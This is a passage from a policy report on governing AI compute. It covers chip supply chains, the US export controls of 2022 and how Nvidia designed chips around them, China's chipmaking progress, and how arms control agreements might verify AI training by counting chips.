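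Public computing has contributed less to direct checks on companies. The NAIRR pilot made safe and trustworthy AI one of its first research themes, and academics can use its machines to study the weaknesses of open models. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the national resource. The institute tests companies' unreleased models, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues wanted, but it is part of the government and tests the models with the companies' permission.

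## The chip supply chain and export controls, 2020 to 2022

A few companies in a few countries dominate the supply chain for the accelerators in the public machines that governments have built. While Stanford was campaigning for a National Research Cloud, researchers at CSET were studying that supply chain as a way to influence how China used AI. The US government later adopted much of their advice about chipmaking equipment, but it restricted chips far more broadly than they had recommended.

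### How companies make an advanced chip

A chip often goes through more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 or more times before it reaches a customer, as Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) explained in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*. Engineers first decide what the chip should do, design its circuit and turn that design into a physical layout. A modern chip has billions of transistors, the switches that do its calculations, so engineers rely on specialised software called electronic design automation (EDA). They also license ready-made circuit designs, called core IP, from companies such as Arm in Britain.

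A factory, or "fab", then builds the chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a film and cover it with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit on the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the film below, clean the wafer and flatten it for the next layer. After dozens of layers, workers cut the wafer into separate chips, test them and package them.

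Intel designs and makes its own chips. Nvidia only designs them and pays a "foundry", such as TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node and names it in nanometres (nm). Each new node, such as 5 nm after 7 nm, fits about twice as many transistors into the same area.

Khan and colleagues estimated who held each step in 2019, counting companies by the location of their headquarters.

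| Step | Share of the industry's value | US | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software (EDA) | 1.5% | 96% | <1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 10% | 56% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | 44% | 2% | 29% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
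| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 22% | 10% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 29% | 5% | 14% |

These figures cover all chips and so understate how concentrated the most advanced work was. Intel, TSMC and Samsung had virtually all the capacity to make processors at 10 nm or better. Nvidia and AMD shared the market for stand-alone GPUs. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. China's best chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nm but could process only 6,000 wafers a month at that node, about 0.2 per cent of the world's capacity at 16 nm or better.

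### CSET's choice of equipment

*The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy* (Buchanan, 2020) divided the inputs of modern AI into computing power, algorithms and data. In February of that year, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), also from CSET, considered which AI inputs export controls could restrict. Flynn thought controls on general-purpose AI software would fail because companies gave it away and wanted others to use it. He thought controls could work on software and data for specific military or surveillance uses, but that existing rules already covered those.

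Flynn preferred to control hardware through the equipment that makes chips. American, Japanese and Dutch companies had 94 per cent of the market for this equipment. Only one company made the most advanced lithography machines. It produced a few dozen a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with orders. These machines are hard to smuggle because they fill rooms, break easily and usually need the manufacturer's staff to install them. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had already identified lithography as a key constraint on China.

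Denying China advanced chips would matter only if older chips were a poor substitute, and CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) argued that they were. Older AI chips have larger transistors that use more electricity, so using them would raise the overall cost of a cutting-edge system at least tenfold. This argument is strong for companies, which have to watch their costs, but weaker for a government willing to pay ten times the price for one very capable military system.

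### A bottleneck to preserve and use

In June 2021, Anderljung and Carlier summarised CSET's case as three claims: a bottleneck existed, the United States should preserve it, and the United States should use it.

The evidence for the bottleneck was good in 2021. China was spending about $15 billion a year on subsidies for its chip industry, but little of this went to equipment and materials, the industry's weakest parts. Of an initial $12.7 billion, about 65 per cent had gone to fabs and only 8 per cent to equipment and materials. The new fabs therefore still depended on foreign machines. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, concluded that China would find it "nearly impossible" to develop or maintain advanced fabs without them.

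Khan (2021) proposed in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that the producing countries preserve the bottleneck by agreeing to refuse equipment to Chinese-owned fabs above a chosen level of technology. He compared four thresholds.

| Deny equipment for chips at | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market affected in 2021 | Khan's assessment |
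|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective, since China already had substantial capacity |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | Less than twice | None | Long-lasting, but perhaps with too little effect |

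A ban on lithography machines alone would be simple and need only Dutch and Japanese cooperation. But China could then concentrate its subsidies on lithography and buy everything else abroad. Khan thought controlling many kinds of equipment would make the problem much harder for China. It would also show the Dutch and Japanese governments that the United States was prepared to give up sales of its own.

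CSET wanted to use the bottleneck more selectively. Khan proposed refusing chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing organisations, human-rights violators and companies working with the military, while allowing sales for peaceful commercial purposes. He also proposed that sellers report who bought AI chips in countries of concern and how many they bought. Governments could then restrict buyers who developed AI unsafely. This proposal, set out in a one-page box, was the most direct link between CSET's export-control work and AI safety.

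### Why control equipment but keep selling chips

A ban on exporting chips to a country affects users there as soon as their existing stock becomes inadequate, while a ban on exporting chipmaking equipment limits the chips that the country can make years later.

Controls on chipmaking equipment and controls on chips also differ in their effects on the seller. Khan reasoned that world demand for chips does not depend on where fabs are, so if China built fewer of them, other countries would build more and buy the same equipment. Equipment makers would lose money for a few years and then recover. A chip designer that lost its Chinese customers would not find others to replace them. Private buyers in China spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, many times what the Chinese government spent on subsidies, and this money helped pay for the next generation of chips.

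Flynn added that a ban on chips without a ban on equipment would create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. His example was TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer that used locally designed processors after the United States stopped Intel from supplying its own, and which became the fastest in the world. He got the dates wrong. The United States blocked Intel's sales in 2015, and TaihuLight took first place in June 2016. The blocked chips were also meant for an upgrade to a different machine, Tianhe-2. China had by then spent years developing the Sunway processors used in TaihuLight, so the case shows that China could replace Intel's chips in a supercomputer, but not that the ban caused it to try.

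CSET's distinction between equipment and chips had a weakness that Flynn and Khan did not fully address. A Chinese planner could see the ban on equipment as proof that chip sales might stop too, yet Flynn and Khan expected China to keep buying chips calmly while the United States openly prevented it from learning to make them.

### GovAI's advice to use the bottleneck sparingly

Markus Anderljung, who wrote GovAI's entry on the subject, agreed that concentrated production could be useful but thought the United States should restrict chips sparingly, at least at first. He expected most of the benefit to depend on continued trade. If China relies on foreign chips, it has more to lose from a conflict, and if its companies buy them openly, the sellers' governments can see roughly how much computing power those companies have.

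He predicted that American policymakers would find it "very difficult not to over utilize the tool", because relations with China were poor and many in Washington believed Chinese companies shared everything with the military. Heavy use would push China to invest in its own chip industry. If that succeeded, the world would have two separate chip industries and outsiders would know less about Chinese AI. Anderljung asked whether the United States could credibly promise Chinese civilian companies that their supply was safe. He also admitted he might be too pessimistic, since the United States had allowed some supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

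When discussing whether to extend export rules to rented cloud computing, he also warned that export controls could tie compute governance too closely to national security and make later global agreements harder to reach.

Researchers at GovAI and CSET worked together. Saif Khan was an author of GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), which thanked Carrick Flynn and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, for comments. People in the two groups mostly agreed that the bottleneck existed, so Anderljung's caution was a disagreement about how to use it.

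### The rules of 7 October 2022

Until 2022, American restrictions on chip exports mostly depended on the buyer. CSET reported in October 2020 that the rules on exports to Chinese military users covered many kinds of chips but probably not GPUs. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced much broader controls.

For chips, exporters needed a licence to send China anything that reached two limits together. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to have a performance score of at least 4,800. The score multiplies the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers used. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

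312 × 16 = 4,992

The US export rule of October 2022 covered Nvidia's A100 chip, which exchanges data at exactly the rule's threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. This threshold targeted large training runs, which depend on fast connections between chips. The rule also scored a chip's performance by multiplying its operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a manufacturer could not lower the score by quoting the slower speeds for longer numbers.

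Another rule required exporters to get a licence for many chips and components, including less powerful ones, if they knew that these would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The rule applied to machines that fit within about 1,200 cubic metres and could perform 100 petaFLOP per second with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers.

The equipment controls set a threshold of roughly 16 nm for processors and separate limits for memory chips. Applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while the government would judge those for foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help advanced Chinese fabs. To stop Chinese companies from ordering restricted chips in Taiwan, the government applied its rules to chips that foreign foundries made with American technology.

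The Commerce Department justified the rules on military and human-rights grounds, saying that advanced computing could help China design weapons of mass destruction, make faster military decisions and run surveillance systems. Three weeks earlier, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan had said that the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and needed as large a lead as possible. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* quoted a blunter statement of the aim, which was to "degrade their ability to try to catch up with us". The rules set no safety requirements for training AI in either country.

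### What can be traced to CSET

The equipment controls closely resemble Khan's proposal. He had recommended a presumption of denial, leniency for foreign-owned fabs, and a threshold of 28 or 16 nm, which he considered the most sustainable. As a fallback, he recommended American controls on chips made abroad with American equipment. All of these appeared in the October rules.

The chip controls differed from Khan's proposal to restrict particular users and uses. They restricted the most powerful AI chips for every buyer in China. Khan also wanted the allies to act together, because broad unilateral controls might send the American industry into decline, but the United States acted first and persuaded the others later. Japan announced equipment controls in May 2023 and the Netherlands in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*. The October rules also had no general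 system for reporting chip sales.

CSET had several ways to reach the people who wrote the rules. In January 2019 it sent its views, in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, to Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce Department official responsible for export controls. The law firm MassPoint noted that the National Security Commission on AI endorsed controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House in 2021. In *Ben Buchanan on AI*, a late 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, Buchanan recalled arriving with many hypotheses he already believed were sound.

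This is good evidence that officials knew CSET's arguments, and the details of the equipment rules make some influence likely. It does not show what the government would have done without CSET. Policy was already moving in this direction, since the Dutch government had stopped EUV sales to China in 2019 and the Trump administration had cut Huawei off from foreign foundries in 2020.

### Redesigned chips

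Nvidia took about a month to produce a chip for China that complied with the new rules. The rules required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of data exchange. The A800 had the same performance score as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, so it did not need a licence. Nvidia did the same with its next generation of chips.

| Chip | Performance score | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | Treatment of sales to China |
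|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then again from that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The Commerce Department later concluded that the redesigned chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSIS (2025) reported. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange limit and added one based on performance per square millimetre, to stop companies from avoiding the rules by selling many small, efficient chips.

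Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below a limit of 2,400. It had about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating power but faster memory. This made it good at inference, because memory speed often matters more than calculating speed when a model generates answers. Inference was becoming more important as models reasoned for longer. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argued that the government should stop the sales, partly because buyers might be using the chips in prohibited supercomputers. Shortly after it was published, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20.

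The episode shows that regulators have to update a technical threshold faster than a company can design around it. The A800 and H800 remained legal to export for most of a year, and buyers could keep the chips they already had after that.

### Smuggling and the loss of visibility

Some buyers smuggled in restricted chips. The government agency that was supposed to check for this had few staff abroad and little information about where chips went after their first sale. The location checks and tracking software of 2025 and 2026 are attempts to fix these problems.

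Khan had recommended starting with the reporting of chip sales and resales, and Anderljung had considered knowledge of these transactions one of the main benefits of the bottleneck. The government instead restricted the chips first, in 2022, and turned to tracking later. Once buyers could no longer purchase the chips legally, they had a reason to hide the ones they had. Estimates of Chinese computing power now have to allow for an unknown number of smuggled chips.

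### What China learned to make

In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older lithography machines and exposed some layers several times to print finer patterns, which costs more and spoils more chips. Khan had said that the Dutch ban on EUV exports would hold China at 7 nm, and this was nearly right. But he had also expected a ban at 16 nm to prevent China from adding advanced capacity, which SMIC still managed to add.

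This was partly because governments were slow to follow Khan's plan. Chinese fabs had months to buy Japanese and Dutch equipment before those countries' controls took effect, and they could keep buying machines for less advanced chips. China accounted for 15 per cent of ASML's revenue in Khan's figures and 36 per cent in 2024. Khan had forecast a temporary fall in equipment makers' revenue, but the immediate effect for ASML was a sharp rise.

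China still struggled to make enough AI chips. In June 2025, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Microsoft alone had expected to have nine times as many by the end of 2024. Chinese companies that cannot buy enough foreign chips have to share a small domestic supply.

CSET estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. It also reported that people close to the project considered 2030 a realistic date for working chips. If they are right, CSET's estimate was slightly too long, though large-scale production could still take years after the first working chips.

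It is harder to say whether the October rules caused China's push for independence. Its national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 increase of 69 per cent was larger than the 2019 increase of 47 per cent, but China was already raising its spending before 2022. Chinese customers' behaviour is clearer evidence for Anderljung's warning. Chinese fabs once preferred foreign equipment because it was better, which left local toolmakers without buyers. The Republic of Agora (2024) published an argument that American controls had "turbocharged" efforts to remove American equipment from Chinese fabs, because customers no longer considered American suppliers reliable. The Republic of Agora (2025) described similar Chinese investment in design software and core IP.

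Khan also considered retaliation, which later became more effective than he expected. He thought rare earths and gallium were the best materials for China to withhold, but that drastic action was unlikely because it would drive companies away. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in December 2024. In 2025 it restricted rare earths, at first mainly in response to tariffs. That November, China and the United States agreed to suspend several measures, including China's newest rare-earth controls and an American rule that extended trade restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

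### The diffusion rule and the return of chip sales

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule on the "diffusion" of AI that would have applied to most of the world. Close allies could buy freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries remained excluded, and everyone else faced limits. The standard limit for a country over three years was a combined performance score of 790 million. For Nvidia's H100, that came to

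790,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 50,000 chips

with larger amounts for companies that accepted security conditions. The rule would have been the nearest thing yet to the worldwide monitoring of chips that GovAI had asked about in 2021. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply, and said that it burdened American companies and insulted friendly countries.

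The administration also changed its mind about the H20. It required export licences in April 2025, said in July that it would grant them, and agreed in August to take 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. A rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case licences, with independent testing and a limit on quantity. By the government's measure, the H200 is more than three times as powerful as the chips restricted in 2022 and almost seven times as powerful as the H20.

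Lutnick's argument resembles Flynn's, but circumstances had changed. Flynn wanted to sell chips while China had no alternative and no urgent reason to develop one. By 2025 China had Huawei's chips and a policy of self-reliance, and officials in Beijing were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had stopped H200s at the border, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch. China could now let in enough foreign chips to relieve its shortage while protecting the market for its own manufacturers.

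### Whether the controls worked

Critics of the controls point to the rise of Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but Chinese competitors have indeed grown. The prediction that chip controls would cripple the American industry has proved wrong so far. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year that included the October rules to $130 billion two years later, because a boom in demand for AI chips elsewhere, which Khan could not have counted on in 2021, more than replaced the lost sales.

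Supporters answer that the controls aimed to limit Chinese computing power, not to stop Chinese AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's success with H800s is poor evidence that chips do not matter, because the company bought them legally while they were still nearly as good as unrestricted chips for training. Its success does show that a well-run company with good engineers can do a lot with a limited supply.

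*Ben Buchanan on AI* argues more modestly that a lead in computing power gives the United States time but not safety. On that view, the October rules were worthwhile only if the United States used the time to improve enforcement, build enough energy capacity and adopt AI well within government. The United States has gained less time than it could have because it was slow to close the loopholes and decided to resume sales.

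## Chips as the thing to count in an arms control agreement

The United States could restrict China's access to chips without its consent, but an arms control agreement needs the consent of every state it binds. Each state will want evidence that the others are complying, and gathering and judging that evidence is called verification. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that chips might make it possible to verify agreements on AI, but they put the idea in an appendix and hedged it heavily.

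### The appendix to the 2020 report

Arms control resembles domestic regulation, except that no outside authority can force a state to comply. Brundage and colleagues explained that states usually rely on reciprocity instead, since a state that breaks an agreement can expect others to break it too. Suspicion is therefore dangerous even when every state is complying, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and start its own secret programme.

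The appendix draws on historical studies to list four conditions under which arms control is more likely to succeed:

1. There is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons.
2. States consider the weapon more horrible than useful.
3. States can find out whether others are complying, through formal inspections or in some other way.
4. The agreement needs only a few states to work.

Wanting restraint is not enough to make an arms control agreement last. Early twentieth-century governments wanted to limit submarine warfare and bombing from the air, but their rules collapsed in wartime.

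AI meets these conditions poorly. It is widely available, it has both civilian and military uses, and there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable applications. Brundage and colleagues therefore thought that a general ban on military AI would probably fail, but that bans on particular uses might succeed. They paid most attention to lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. States had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

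Hardware seemed more promising than code, data or trained models, which can spread at almost no cost and so are a poor measure of what an organisation can do. One proposal called hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle", for two reasons. A chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, and manufacturers have to make every chip from physical materials that people can count, track and inspect.

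The finite speed is useful because it sets a ceiling that does not depend on anyone's honesty. Suppose inspectors confirm that a state has 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 teraFLOP per second. In a year the chips can perform at most

1,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The state could not complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in that year even if the chips ran nonstop, and the inspectors can establish this without seeing any code. But this limit accounts only for the chips they know about, and it does not show what the owner did with them.

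Brundage and colleagues suggested that export controls and on-site inspections, which governments already use for other physical goods, might also work for computing hardware. They also imagined a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons. They cautioned in a footnote that the discussion was exploratory and that acting on it would involve major practical challenges. In another footnote, they raised the possibility of limiting physical features of AI-enabled weapons, such as range or payload. They did not propose a limit on training or say who would count the chips.

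### Searching weapons for AI chips

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), published by CSET in February 2021, set out methods an inspector could use to tell whether a machine such as a military drone contained AI, and which of its functions the AI could control. The methods were for finding chips inside weapons, not training runs in data centres. They might show that a drone cannot fire without a human decision, but not how much compute went into training its software.

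Many experts believed that such an inspection required access to all of the drone's software, since an AI program could be hidden in any part the inspector had not seen. No military was likely to agree to that. Mittelsteadt proposed dividing the machine into two kinds of zones. Secret parts, including the operating system, would be "quarantine zones". Inspectors could not enter these and would assume they contained AI. The parts that matter to the treaty would be "verification zones", open to inspection.

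For the drone, the weapon-release system would be a verification zone and the fuel system could stay in a quarantine zone. The inspector would trace where the release system gets its instructions. If they can come from a quarantine zone, AI might be giving the order to fire. If they come only from a transparent source that leads back to a human, the drone complies with the agreement. Designers could leave out any physical connection between the zones or route all instructions through a checkpoint, a short program that an inspector can read. A checkpoint might let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block an instruction to fire.

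States that did not want anyone reading their code could allow a hardware inspection instead. If the release system contains no AI chip and has no connection to a part that does, AI probably doesn't control it. The inspection reveals fewer secrets because an inspector can't work out a chip's design by looking at it. Mittelsteadt considered the method blunt and best suited to a first check. Ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and that may be fast enough for a small drone. Inspectors would need a reliable way to recognise AI chips among many designs. That has become harder since 2021 because manufacturers now routinely build AI circuits into the general-purpose processors of phones and laptops.

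An owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left, so Mittelsteadt also looked for ways to detect changes. Inspectors could record a hash of the approved code, the same kind of digital fingerprint that remote attestation uses, and compare it with a new hash at the next visit. A device on the drone could also broadcast the hash at intervals. He worried that someone might break the hash function, though he thought this extremely unlikely. A more likely problem is that a new hash shows only that the code has changed, not how. Armed forces update their software often, and fixing one line changes the hash as thoroughly as adding an illegal command to fire.

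Mittelsteadt also proposed monitoring the electromagnetic radiation that computers give off (Van Eck radiation). A sensor trained on a drone's normal patterns would report unfamiliar ones without reading the code. In research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a similar technique detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. That figure does not show how often the technique would raise false alarms on a drone in service. He noted that emissions change as circuits wear out, that power lines and radar jammers interfere with them, and that neural networks may produce more varied patterns than other software.

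Other challenges were political. Existing weapons are too interconnected to divide neatly, checkpoints might slow them down, and openness to inspectors could help hackers. Mittelsteadt expected that a determined state could still cheat. He took his standard from the American arms control negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect a significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it.

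### What an agreement could limit

Paul Scharre, who had signed the 2020 report, developed its four conditions further with Megan Lamberth in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. CNAS published the paper five days after the American chip controls of October 2022. They distinguished between whether states want an agreement and whether it can work. A weapon's military value matters most to whether states want an agreement. For example, most states have given up chemical weapons, but nuclear-armed states have kept their nuclear weapons, although these cause far more suffering.

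Scharre and Lamberth compared a promise of "no AI" in warfare to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. Nobody could have kept such a promise or even said what it covered, but governments did ban some products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets. For narrower agreements on AI, Scharre and Lamberth considered four things that states could check.

| What states would check | Example | Main difficulty |
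|---|---|---|
| Software, through intrusive inspections | The code of an autonomous weapon | Inspections may expose weaknesses, and the owner can update the code afterwards |
| Physical characteristics | A ban on all small armed drones, with or without AI | States also give up weapons that did not worry anyone |
| Observable behaviour | How autonomous ships act near other ships | Some uses, such as nuclear command, are out of sight |
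| Computing hardware | Specialised chips or large clusters | The chips must be essential to the banned capability and possible to trace |

Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles because a missile is easier to see than the type of warhead it carries. Counting chips would follow the same reasoning, using chips as a proxy for the capabilities of the models trained on them. Limiting chips would be much more disruptive, though, because most AI chips do civilian work, whereas intermediate-range missiles have no civilian market.

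The CNAS paper is cautious about hardware. It notes that cheaper training could spread capabilities and that export controls could, as Anderljung had warned, encourage rival chip industries, so that a later agreement would need the cooperation of more producers. It also warns that under continuous monitoring like Mittelsteadt's, a routine software update on the eve of a conflict could set off an alert and convince other states that the system's owner was cheating. Lamberth and Scharre returned to the features that make AI hard to control, and to steps that could improve the chances of an agreement, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

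A limit on training compute would meet the 2020 conditions better than a ban on military AI would. It would set a numerical line, even if people dispute how to count FLOP, and it could start with very few states, because American and Chinese companies train most of the largest models. It would do worst on military value, because governments that expect AI to decide future wars have little reason to want a limit, even one that inspectors could easily verify.

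### What nuclear inspections achieved

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, asked whether states could verify rules about training models on thousands of specialised chips. One of his examples was a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a certain level. Counting chips would not be enough to verify such a rule, so he assumed that the chips would contain hardware-enabled mechanisms.

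He compared this problem with three kinds of nuclear agreement. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the accounts. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, verified limits on each other's arsenals with satellites and, under some treaties, inspections. About 300 stations around the world monitor compliance with test bans by listening for explosions and sampling the air.

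Baker found that the strongest system of each kind had no known major failures, but earlier and weaker systems had some. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, originally concentrated on sites that states declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite IAEA inspections, and governments then gave the inspectors much stronger powers. An agreement about chips would probably have the same weak point. Checking a declared data centre is manageable, but finding an undeclared one depends on intelligence agencies, informants and purchase records.

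Baker was optimistic, with conditions. He identified three obstacles and argued that states had overcome similar ones before:

- **Secrecy.** States might have to reveal where their data centres are. Nearly all states have already revealed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases.
- **Cost.** His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting large data centres at or below what states accept for nuclear non-proliferation.
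- **Lack of precedent.** Strong nuclear systems grew out of weak ones. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

These comparisons assume that engineers can develop secure, private and affordable chip mechanisms, and that nobody can get around the rules by using ordinary consumer chips. Baker also acknowledged that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority at the time and would probably accept less expense and inconvenience for it.

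One of his successful cases, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, points to a further limit. The United States concluded that Russia had developed a missile the treaty banned, could not persuade Russia to reverse the violation, and left the treaty in 2019. Brundage and colleagues had made the general point in 2020 that verification can expose a cheat, but other states have to decide what to do about it.

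### Chips compared with fissile material

The nuclear comparison depends on how closely chips resemble fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear weapon. Sastry and colleagues compared the two in an appendix to their 2024 paper. Miners and processors turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants turn into reactor fuel or weapons material. Similarly, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. The match is inexact because a chip does not become part of the model. A chip is closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant.

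| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Every nuclear weapon needs it | The largest models need thousands, but some dangerous models need few |
| Producers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that nuclear exporters jointly control | A single company at some steps |
| Detection | Gives off radiation | Gives off no radiation, though large clusters use a lot of power |
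| Civilian use | Mainly energy, at a limited number of sites | Ordinary business and research, in many places |
| Critical amount | Fixed by physics | Changes with chips, methods and time |
| Existing stock | Declared and inspected in most countries | No international register |

Chips have fewer producers than nuclear material, so a treaty could start its records at a handful of factories. Chips are also separate objects that can carry serial numbers, while nuclear material often passes through a plant as a liquid or powder that inspectors can only measure approximately. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors measure it to within 1 per cent, they could fail to notice a loss of 80 kilograms. A count of chips has no such measurement error, although someone can still falsify it.

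Nuclear material is easier to detect than chips. Inspectors can identify uranium and plutonium by their radiation, and they can wipe a surface and find microscopic particles long after someone has moved the material. Customs officers can't detect chips by radiation, and chips leave no trace in a room once they have been removed.

Chips are also less necessary for AI than fissile material is for nuclear weapons. A country with a weapon design still needs fissile material to build the weapon, but someone who obtains a trained model's parameters can skip the training and run the model on far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues found no obvious nuclear parallel to this. The theft or publication of a single file of parameters could undo much of what an agreement on training had achieved.

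*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nuclear inspectors make physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable method can detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Research into how neural networks reach their outputs is not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence. The objection is right about models, but inspectors can physically count chips, and others can repeat the count. That count measures what a state could train, not how dangerous the result is. An agreement about compute would therefore be easier to verify than one about dangerous capabilities, but less closely tied to the danger.

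### How many chips would matter

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. For decades it has set this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The chip-time method, rearranged, gives an equivalent figure for chips:

chips needed = training FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

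For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, on Nvidia's H100 chips at 30 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, this gives

10²⁵ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 4,300 chips

The same calculation for two older Nvidia chips shows how quickly the answer changes.

| Chip | Year introduced | A run the size of GPT-3's | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1,100 | 34,000 | 340,000 |
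| A100 | 2020 | 430 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 140 | 4,300 | 43,000 |

The number of chips needed for the same run fell by a factor of eight in five years. A developer who took a year instead of 90 days would need only about a quarter as many chips, and more efficient algorithms reduce the compute required. Negotiators could express the limit in FLOP so that faster chips would not affect it, but they would still have to revise it as training methods improved, and every party would have to agree to each revision.

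These numbers are small compared with the number of chips in civilian use. A cluster of 4,300 chips would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of the GPUs that Microsoft expected to have by the end of 2024. It would also be hard to spot from outside. If each chip used about 1.25 kilowatts, as in the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues describe, the cluster would draw roughly 5 megawatts before cooling, which is unremarkable for a data centre. The 43,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 54 megawatts and be much harder to disguise.

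Nuclear specialists also estimate "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium in its most readily usable form within about a month. For a declared cluster of H100s at 30 per cent utilisation, the equivalent times would be:

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
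|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 39 days | 390 days |
| 100,000 chips | 4 days | 39 days |

If inspectors visited the larger cluster every month, they would probably arrive during a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could start and finish between visits. Large data centres would therefore need either continuous monitoring or chips that keep reliable records.

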